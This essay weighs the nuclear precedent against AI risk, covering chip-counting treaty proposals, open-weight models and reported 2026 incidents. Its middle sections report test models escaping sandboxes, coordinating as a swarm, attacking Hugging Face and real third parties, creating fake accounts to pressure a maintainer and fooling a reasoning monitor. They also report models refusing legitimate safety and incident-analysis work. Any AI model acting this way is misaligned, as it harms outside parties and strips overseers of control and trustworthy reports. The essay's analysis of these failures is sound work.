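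AI chips have to be housed somewhere, and a large data centre is hard to hide. One H100, an Nvidia AI chip, draws about as much electricity as a home. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts find data centres in satellite images by looking for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then estimate a site's power from the number and size of its fans. As of 3 December 2026, they estimated that their database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be between 30 and 79 per cent.

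This is impressive for a small group without spies or inspectors, but it doesn't show that the method can find sites somebody wants to hide, because companies announce many of their data centres and file public permits for them. The method also tends to miss sites below 100 megawatts, and some of Amazon's buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without any visible fans. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that the images cannot show the chips. A hidden data centre also lacks some of the clues that give away a nuclear plant. Chips are not radioactive, as Hatz notes in the review of the nuclear analogy, so inspectors can't look for traces on walls or in the air.

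### An agreement to count chips

The most detailed plan for using this chokepoint comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. They measure training in FLOP, the number of individual calculations it takes. The main terms are these:

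- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Governments find the existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and track new chips from the factory.
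- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the rules harder to verify.
- The coalition restricts exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. It can impose sanctions on violators and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects.

The limit is low compared with recent training runs. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and newer models have probably taken more.

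The table gives a rough calculation of what different numbers of chips could do. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and developers might get half of that in practice. For the third row, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the computing power of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The last row scales that estimate up to the largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, using the figure in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* that the Huawei site is 7 per cent of its size.

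| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the proposed limit | 2 years | 990 years |
| 5,000, worth about $160 million | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 81,000, Huawei's Horinger site | 3.4 hours | 71 days |
| 1.2 million, Colossus 2 | 14 minutes | 5 days |

Smuggled chips could be used to exceed the proposed limit much more easily than to match today's frontier. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China. That would buy about 5,000 H100s. Training on that many chips could exceed the proposed limit in a little over two days, but it would take three years to match the computation used to train Grok 4, and the frontier would have advanced by then.

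Crossing the limit differs from getting 25 kilograms of uranium-235, though, because physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, while nobody knows how much training makes an AI system dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore chose a cautious number.

Registering new chips at the factories would also miss the chips that already exist. In January 2026 the world had over 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), an estimate based on financial reports and analysts' figures. If capacity keeps doubling every nine months, inspectors who start registering chips at the factories will cover half of the total within nine months and seven eighths within 27 months. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unregistered chips, not their share of the total, and 15 million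 H100 equivalents would be enough for 185 sites like Horinger. This problem shrinks somewhat with time, because chips fail or become too expensive to run within years, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years.

Nearly all AI chips have legitimate uses, so even registered ones need monitoring. The same chip can run a customer-service chatbot in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Uranium is easier to check, because an inspector can measure how enriched a sample is, and few civilian purposes require 90 per cent. Nuclear inspectors still face a milder version of the problem, since the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs.

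Scher describes some possible solutions. The chips could report on their own work, but today's chips are not secure enough against a government that owns them and wants to cheat. Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips, which would hamper a large training run much more than it would hamper answering questions. They could also repeat a small sample of the calculations to check that the owner had reported them honestly. Scher calls this early-stage research.

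The harder problem is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. After six years at that rate, matching Grok 4 would take about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. This is within the proposed limit, and 16 chips could do it in about 16 months. A single idea can also reduce the computing power needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

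Nuclear technology improved too. Centrifuges use far less electricity than the giant plants that enriched uranium for the first American bombs, so enrichment became easier to hide. But no discovery has cut the amount of plutonium in a bomb by two-thirds, let alone done so year after year.

This is why the proposal bans research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues think it would be feasible to verify the research ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, though Scher considers verification one of the plan's weak points. Verification is also becoming harder. AI agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering, as Rendall and colleagues observe, so tracking human researchers covers less of the research than it used to.

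### Copying and running a model

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that developers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can copy them as easily as any other large file. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once somebody releases the weights.

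Copying also defeats the basic method of nuclear inspection, which is to compare how much material a plant should have with how much it does have. A thief who takes 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves the plant 8 kilograms short, but one who copies a model leaves the original in place. Governments can also partly reverse mistakes with nuclear material. After the Cold War, the United States bought fuel that Russia had made by diluting 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme, and burned it in power stations. A government could not buy back a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

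Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, since developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for skills useful in cyberattacks, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

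All these estimates are under a year, and the lagging models can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The makers of the Firefox browser had published security fixes but not yet sent them to users, and the model turned these fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Users can remove any safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

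The spread of such models is hard to measure. In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and said that "much of that use is hard to track". The report focuses on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026). The committees' chairmen warn that removing the models later could take years and cost billions, as happened with Huawei's telephone network equipment.

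Their main worry is dependence on China, not human extinction, and their first recommendation is to build an American alternative. If that means more and better open-weight models from American companies, it would reduce the dependence and make AI spread faster. The report also says that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. A developer can do this by training its own model on a leading model's answers. Renting out a model can therefore help competitors catch up even if the weights stay secret.

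Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. DeepSeek-R1 fits in the memory of 16 H100s, a cluster small enough to go unmonitored under the proposed agreement, which is meant to allow the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that if someone trains a model that is dangerous to run, governments will need more invasive measures to control its use as well. Those measures would also have to cover smaller and smaller computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

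### What the scarcity of chips can do

Training a frontier model in 2026 takes tens of thousands of scarce chips, which come from a handful of factories and run in buildings that satellites can see. This keeps almost everyone from training one, so the pessimists' claim that AI has no equivalent of fissile material is too strong. But the barrier is less durable than the nuclear one, because it depends on companies and export rules and because a given level of ability takes less computing power each year.

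The pessimists are largely right about running or copying a model. The only strong barrier to either is secrecy, which protects a model until somebody steals or publishes the weights. A law could forbid publishing the weights of models above a certain level of ability, but it would have to apply in every country with a capable developer, and a single release would be permanent.

A scarcity of chips could keep outsiders from building dangerous AI without restraining the companies that already have chips. The difficulty of making plutonium kept the bomb from terrorists and most governments, yet the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of warheads. In the pessimists' scenario, one of the companies with the most chips builds the first misaligned superintelligence, and a shortage elsewhere would not prevent that. Scarcity could help only if governments used their control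 over the chip supply to limit the leading companies too.

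## Does it matter that a bomb does not act on its own?

Guards at a plutonium store have to worry about thieves, fires and careless colleagues, but not about the plutonium. For many pessimists this is the most important difference between nuclear weapons and advanced AI. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a country's scientists need not fear a bomb outsmarting them and "deciding it would rather not be owned". Spelled out, the reply runs like this:

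1. A state that builds a bomb owns it. The bomb makes no plans, makes no copies of itself and hides nothing, so it goes off only if a person sets it off or something breaks.
2. Nuclear safeguards therefore had to cope with human error, human intent and faulty equipment, but never with a weapon that was trying to get past them.
3. A misaligned AI system might try to get past its safeguards, and a more capable system would be better at it.
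4. The success of nuclear safeguards is therefore weak evidence that safeguards on AI would hold.

Suppose a safeguard has one flaw, and a random fault has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting it. A single accident will almost certainly do no harm. But an agent that makes 20,000 attempts, each with the same chance, has an 86 per cent chance of getting through, and a higher chance if it learns from its failures.

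The third step is a prediction about several abilities, and a system could have some without the others. It might act without a command, work around obstacles to reach a goal, copy itself or deceive people. The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence about each ability.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them 898 very hard hacking exercises, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and meant each copy to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies that were stuck used shared company software as a message board, found a way onto the internet and searched other companies' computers for answers. They divided up the work, and some called themselves a "swarm". They got into dozens of Hugging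 Face's servers and then took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, before an alert on 19 July led staff to them.

People had told the models to solve the exercises, but OpenAI describes what followed as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Most of the models already had an answer that OpenAI's grading program would have accepted, but they had read online about a stricter program, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

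In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four break-ins by its own models. The instructions in each test said the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

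Anthropic had at first called these closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it no longer took that reasoning at face value. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and gave it clearer signs that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but continued to attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and had been reckless about the consequences.

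The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in tests where it had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 10 runs out of 122 in which a model acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

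In October, AISI published a study of why this happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run when they let it carry on with its task. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

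They also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, to see how often each would try to attack someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack | Main stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
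| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

The rate rose with each OpenAI model and fell in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5, but both trends are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. The later Claude models often raised the suspicion that their alignment was being tested, which may be why they behaved well. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of its runs, so its rate of 60 per cent is probably the most reliable. GPT-5.5's rate of zero offers limited reassurance, because a more capable model would meet fewer practical obstacles.

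All these tests asked models to break into computers, with the usual safeguards against hacking reduced or switched off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and controls could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But companies often run their newest models under conditions like those of these tests, to learn what a model can do before they release it.

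### Copying and deception

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident describes no attempt by a model to copy its own weights to outside computers, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four cases. But models have some of the skills needed to copy themselves. In 2025 AISI's RepliBench tests split self-copying into steps, such as obtaining computing power. The best models managed many of the steps but struggled with others, including identity checks. In 2026 Mythos 5 got around an obstacle of that kind when it tried to open an account.

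METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The term refers to AI agents that run without their developer's knowledge or permission.

Self-copying may be less important than pessimists suggest, but this should not reassure optimists. If a developer already runs thousands of copies of a model, the model can act in large numbers without making more. OpenAI itself had started all the copies that attacked Hugging Face, and they only had to find one another.

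The evidence on deception is mixed. Mythos 5 misled outsiders with its fake accounts, and Anthropic called its conduct in the British test "a severe form of dishonesty". But Anthropic found no attempt in its own four incidents to hide anything from the company. Although anyone could have read the models' reasoning, Mythos 5's was persuasive enough that it could have escaped notice without trying to. When Anthropic later gave the Mythos 5 transcript to an automated monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor accepted the model's claim that the targets were simulated and would not have raised an alarm.

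In a few studies, models did something closer to lying. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put models in simulated workplaces, where some of them covertly changed code, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. But in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. None of this behaviour resembles the patient concealment in the pessimists' scenario, though such tests are poorly suited to finding it.

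### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low". The company had earlier rated it "very low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the new rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.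 Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

An AI that is safe only because it lacks certain abilities stops being safe once it gains them. The largest hydrogen bomb was more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was no more able to escape its guards. In AI, the skills that make a model worth selling, such as writing code and working for hours without help, are also the ones it would need to evade control. Those skills are improving quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again found catastrophic risk low for July's models, but it also found that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they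 had between March 2024 and October 2025.

An optimist can answer that more capable AI need not be more dangerous. When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the difference, but it is cautious because the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

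### Officers, spies and the Dead Hand

An obvious objection to the pessimists' reply is that nuclear safety has always involved controlling agents. Missile crews, generals and heads of state made their own decisions, and some people worked against the system. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while he was a trusted colleague at Los Alamos. For forty years each superpower also searched the other's forces for weaknesses, as patiently as pessimists expect a hostile AI to. Humanity therefore has more practice at containing clever adversaries than one would expect from comparing AI with plutonium.

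Some of that practice carries over to AI. American rules forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, and a missile launch takes at least two officers. AI developers do something similar when they use one model to check another's actions. OpenAI had not switched on its checking system for those tests, and found afterwards that the system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. But a two-party rule works only if the second party judges independently, and the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning did not.

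The objection is weaker when applied to superintelligence. Fuchs was about as clever as the people he deceived, and he went to prison when they caught him. The nuclear record is evidence that institutions can usually control agents about as clever as the people in charge of them, but it includes no case of people controlling anything much cleverer than themselves.

Some nuclear systems were also partly automatic. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the General Staff, a small crew in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch. The crew could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles below.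 According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership decided against it.

Perimeter is only a small exception to the claim that nuclear weapons do not act on their own. It followed conditions its builders had fixed, and it could not look for another way to launch if those conditions were not met. The decision to keep a crew is more useful to optimists, because the Soviet government was under great pressure to guarantee retaliation and still chose not to leave the last step to a machine.

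### Is AI still a tool?

Many critics of the pessimists think it is wrong to describe AI as an agent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control. Bill Gates has become much gloomier about AI, but he also worries mostly about people. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) lists the main dangers in his August essay as job losses, emboldened criminals and harm to children's development, none of which requires an AI system to act against its owner.

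The break-ins fit this view better than the headlines suggested. The testers had asked the models to break into computers, and the models were trying to succeed. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats the incidents as containment failures that familiar security practices could have prevented. Anthropic agrees that its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

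OpenAI's incident is harder to explain in this way. Its staff had tested the isolated environment before using it, and the models escaped by finding and combining flaws that nobody had known about. A plutonium container may also have unknown flaws, but plutonium can't search for them and use them to escape.

It is also not very reassuring that the goals came from people. The agents attacked another company to get a test score, so a harmless goal did not make their methods harmless. Some of them also stopped working on their own exercises and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Pessimists have long predicted something like this, arguing that resources help with almost any aim. One experimental model behaving this way for a few days is limited support for a general law, and the agents often got in each other's way, but this is more evidence than pessimists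 had a year earlier.

I think the tool view is right about most of the harm AI does today, and the pessimists are right that a tool that chooses its own methods needs a kind of safeguard that bombs never needed. The incidents don't settle whether future systems will have lasting aims of their own, which the pessimists' larger conclusion depends on.

### Agents can refuse

Unlike a bomb, an AI system can choose to attack someone, but it can also refuse to do harm. At Hugging Face, some agents read the message board, described what was happening as unethical and took no further part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that its target was real, although it carried on in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after it failed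 to find a way to abandon its task.

A refusal gives more protection when a plan needs everyone's cooperation. On the submarine B-59, three officers had to agree before the crew could fire the nuclear torpedo. If each had independently had a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, there would have been a 12.5 per cent chance that all three did. At Hugging Face, any willing agent could carry on without the others. If 1,000 agents each independently have a 99 per cent chance of refusing, there is only about a 0.004 per cent chance that they all refuse. Agents can also persuade each other to continue. One paused because it had no permission to attack a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

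Developers could follow the submarine's example and require several systems, or a person, to consent to a dangerous action. They would still have to balance obedience against judgment, as armed forces do. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him because it wanted officers who would obey. AI developers want a system that refuses to help a terrorist but lets them switch it off or retrain it. A system that can judge orders may misjudge, and refuse to be switched off or retrained.

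Models already refuse some legitimate work. Souly and colleagues found that two of Anthropic's models frequently refused to help with safety research. When Hugging Face's security team asked Claude models to analyse records of the attack, safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish the investigators from attackers. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

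AI therefore helped investigate an attack by AI, and such help is probably the most practical advantage of a technology that can act. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that models good at hacking can help security teams find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them. Nuclear weapons were much less useful for defending against nuclear attacks. Both superpowers built nuclear-tipped missiles to shoot down incoming warheads, but neither could have stopped a large attack. AI could be far better at defence, provided the defending systems are themselves trustworthy.

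### AI in nuclear decisions

A bomb does not act on its own, but a government could let AI decide when to use it. In a widely discussed study from February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them, mostly in tactical strikes rather than all-out attacks on cities.

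These simulations are a poor guide to what the models would do with real weapons. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model playing a leader in a nuclear crisis may be imitating thrillers and war games in which such crises escalate. In AISI's experiments, Mythos 5 gave sensible answers about harm and then attacked anyway, so a model's choices in one setting may not predict its choices in another. That is a reason to doubt reassuring simulations as well as alarming ones.

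AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the situation in these simulations will not arise. There has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to train such a system on, and an enemy might fool it with false data. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and an American law calls for keeping a human involved. A study of more than 9,000 AI projects on which China's armed forces had invited proposals found none for nuclear decisions. The article's main argument is that political leaders rarely lack confidence in their own judgement and will not hand over the most important decision of their lives, with authoritarian leaders the least likely to do so.

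The argument is convincing about the order to launch, and the history of Perimeter supports it. It is less convincing about advice. AI Frontiers doubts that any leader would blindly follow a machine, but AI could influence a decision in less obvious ways. If officials use it to sort warnings and summarise intelligence, a president with ten minutes to decide will rely largely on its summaries to understand the crisis. Petrov and other Soviet officers recognised false alarms partly because they distrusted their equipment. People would have much more trust in a system that was almost always right, so they would be less likely to catch its rare mistakes.

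AI Frontiers itself raises the concern that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war, by speeding up arms races, spreading false information and shortening the time for decisions. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of attack and choose a response. Hypersonic weapons that use AI to steer around radars and defences could reduce this to less than ten minutes. The pressure would be greatest for a government that, unlike the Soviet Union in 1983, believed it had to launch before enemy warheads landed.

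Keeping a person in charge is also an imperfect safeguard. Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Herbert Lin, a specialist in security policy, argued in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2020) that human minds cope badly with nuclear decisions. People often feel more for one identifiable victim than for a million anonymous ones, and they tend to let a single goal such as national security outweigh everything else. Slovic and Lin feared that social media would encourage leaders to judge faster and more emotionally. Convincing fake videos and shorter warning times would add to that pressure. If this happens, eighty years without nuclear war will be a weaker guide even to the risk of future nuclear war, because the leaders who avoided it had more time to think and fewer reasons to doubt what they saw.

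## Can pessimists reject the nuclear precedent and still appeal to it?

Pessimists say that nuclear weapons are a poor guide to AI, yet they often cite them. In 2023, Gates and hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the danger of human extinction from AI to the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounts that Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons and that the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI. Critics suspect that pessimists accept the precedent when it alarms people or supports controls, and reject it when it reassures people.

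Yudkowsky and Soares are the clearest case. On the If Anyone Builds It website they list ten ways in which superintelligence is harder to manage than the bomb. On another page of the site, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they use the nuclear record to argue that an international ban on superintelligence could work:

1. Leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including themselves, would not want to build it. Even North Korea, which broke international law to get the bomb, has never used it.
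2. A leader who did not understand would face a coalition of major powers that treated any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives.
3. The coalition would monitor compliance, as members of weapons treaties do, and would use military force as a last resort, even at the risk of war.
4. This method has worked before. Humanity has done "a pretty good job at managing nuclear proliferation", no large-scale nuclear war has happened although many experts predicted one, and in June 2025 the United States bombed Iran to disrupt its nuclear programme.
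5. A ban that held for another eighty years might give humanity enough time.

The fourth step includes the very fact that optimists cite. Mueller could have written the part about the experts.

### Living with the bomb and limiting who had it

The 2023 statement is easy to defend because it compares the size of two dangers, and two things can be equally dangerous without being alike. An astronomer could rank a large asteroid alongside nuclear war without thinking that deterrence would prevent an impact. The comparison still has a drawback for pessimists, because anyone who hears that AI is like nuclear war may reply that people have lived with that danger for eighty years.

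The appeal to treaties needs a longer defence. Pessimists can say they accept that governments can limit who builds a dangerous technology, but reject the claim that humanity can live safely with one once it exists. The first claim rests on the small number of nuclear states and what kept it small, while the second rests on the crises, the false alarms and the absence of war.

These claims are separate. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, the first claim would be false, but it would still be true that only four states had built the bomb by then. If 25 states had built it, as Kennedy feared, and none had used it, the first claim would look stronger than it does now and the second would be false.

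For the same reason, a pessimist can attribute survival to luck and still call nonproliferation a success. The outcome on the submarine B-59 depended on a few men on one afternoon, whereas the number of nuclear states depended on decisions by dozens of governments over decades. By Bleek's count, 21 of the countries that explored a weapons programme never acquired a usable weapon, which is too many to attribute to chance alone. Nonproliferation was lucky in another way, because fissile material happens to be hard to produce. A pessimist who emphasises this kind of luck should expect a ban to work less well on something easier to make.

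Yudkowsky and Soares blur the distinction when they count the absence of nuclear war as a success for their method. They can do this only if they don't also attribute it to luck. In the list of ten contrasts, they say that world leaders "put real work into avoiding it". Their position is then that people can manage a danger once everyone recognises it, and that most people do not yet recognise the danger from AI. This is consistent, and close to the claim about restraint that Mueller takes from *The New York Times*.

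Appealing to the nuclear precedent limits how pessimistic they can be. Suppose a pessimist gives humanity a 5 per cent chance of surviving without an effective ban and certain survival with one. If there is a 30 per cent chance that governments adopt a ban and, judging by the nuclear record, a 70 per cent chance that it holds, the overall chance of survival is about 25 per cent. Someone who thinks that a ban would probably work but that humanity is almost certainly doomed must think governments are very unlikely to adopt one.

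### What a ban would have to achieve

Nonproliferation has gone well by a forgiving standard. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, one later gave them up, and people still call the record good because they had feared many more. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban would fail if even one builder got around it.

Little in the nuclear record shows governments preventing the first bomb. The nearest attempt was Leo Szilard's effort to persuade other physicists to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a weapon. Hatz reports that Katja Grace's study of this effort found limited or ambiguous success. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years after Hiroshima and let five states keep their nuclear weapons. If five states or companies could build superintelligence, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of complying with a ban, the chance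 that all five complied would be 59 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, each would need a 98 per cent chance of complying.

One difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence favours the pessimists. Governments wanted the bomb because it brought security and prestige, but if pessimists are right, whoever builds a superintelligence dies with everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise that this deters leaders only if they believe it. They grant that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they think the real danger is far greater. A ban would also have the advantage of treating all countries alike, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not.

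A ban could still appeal to leaders who do not share the pessimists' near-certainty. Suppose a leader values winning the race at 10 units and counts the death of everyone as a loss of 100. Building is worthwhile at a 5 per cent risk, since 0.95 × 10 is more than 0.05 × 100, but not once the risk exceeds about 9 per cent. However, a leader who expects a rival to build anyway will accept a higher risk, so each government needs to believe in the danger and trust that the others do too.

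Other differences that pessimists cite against the reassuring precedent also count against a ban:

- **Materials.** Horowitz and Kahn describe the nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. A pessimist who insists that AI has no equivalent of fissile material has given up the best tool for enforcing a ban. Soares and Yudkowsky's own institute relies on chips for this purpose, but the scarcer chips are, the weaker the reply that AI lacks a chokepoint.
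- **Profit.** Governments that renounced the bomb gave up something that no company was selling to the public. A ban on more capable AI would take away the product that the leading developers are racing to sell.
- **Visibility.** Hiroshima showed everyone what a bomb does, and a nuclear test shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres. A training run that produced a dangerous system might look just like the previous one.
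- **Copying.** Inspectors can still guard uranium after a country has enriched it, but a model may spread beyond recall within hours. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to work before the system existed, at a time when the danger was still a matter of argument.

None of these differences makes a ban impossible. Governments could draw on more than fifty years of inspections under over a dozen nuclear agreements, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). But pessimists who use the differences to dismiss the optimists' precedent can't leave them out when describing their own.

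### After the strike on Iran

The attack on Iran shows that powerful states will sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme. It is a weaker precedent for enforcing a treaty, because the United States and Israel acted on their own judgement and Israel has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The results are also mixed. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). But Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since then, and it has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity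 of 25 kilograms. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month.

Shortly before the attack, Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the strikes began but had to cancel. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Strikes in that war also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening further attacks.

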